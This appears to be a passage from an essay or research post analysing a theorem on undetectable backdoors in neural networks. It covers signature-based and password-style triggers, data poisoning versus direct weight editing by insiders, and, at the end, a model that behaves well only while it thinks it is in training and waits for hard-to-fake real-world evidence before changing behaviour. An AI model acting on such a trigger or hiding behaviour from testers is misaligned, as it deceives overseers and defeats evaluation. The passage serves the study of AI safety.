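One reply to the theorem is that training doesn't produce digital signatures by accident, and Bogdanov and colleagues give good reasons to accept this. Cryptographic systems almost always come from careful design, small changes can destroy their security, and they rely on rigid arithmetic that networks don't easily learn from noisy data. The known accidental changes, such as GPT-4o's reaction to fishing trips, are also much easier to trigger.

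Bogdanov and colleagues found an exception. Some networks first compress the input by multiplying it by a large random matrix. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently find two different inputs that such a matrix maps to almost the same output. This shows that this kind of difficulty can arise without anyone designing it. It doesn't show that ordinary updates hide differences, because it concerns two inputs to one model, whereas a checkpoint search looks for one input that separates two models.

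However, a change can be infeasible to find even without cryptography. A long random password is enough if the tester can only query the models and an incomplete password has no effect. Training can make a model respond to such a password, but part of the password often works too, and Khilar found that the weights may contain traces of it. A signature check is much harder to get past because the weights don't contain the signing key in any form. The reply is therefore more reassuring for a developer who has both sets of weights than for an outside customer.

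The risk also depends on what an attacker can do. Someone who can only add examples to the training data would have to get the model to learn a signature check from them, which seems very difficult. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data would also leave detectable traces. An employee or supplier who can edit the weights directly doesn't have to train the model to learn the check, and is the kind of attacker the theorem describes.

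The designer could also be the model itself. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility that a model behaves well only while it thinks it is in training. A capable model of this kind with web access might wait for evidence that testers can't easily fake before behaving differently, such as consistent news coverage of an event across many sites.
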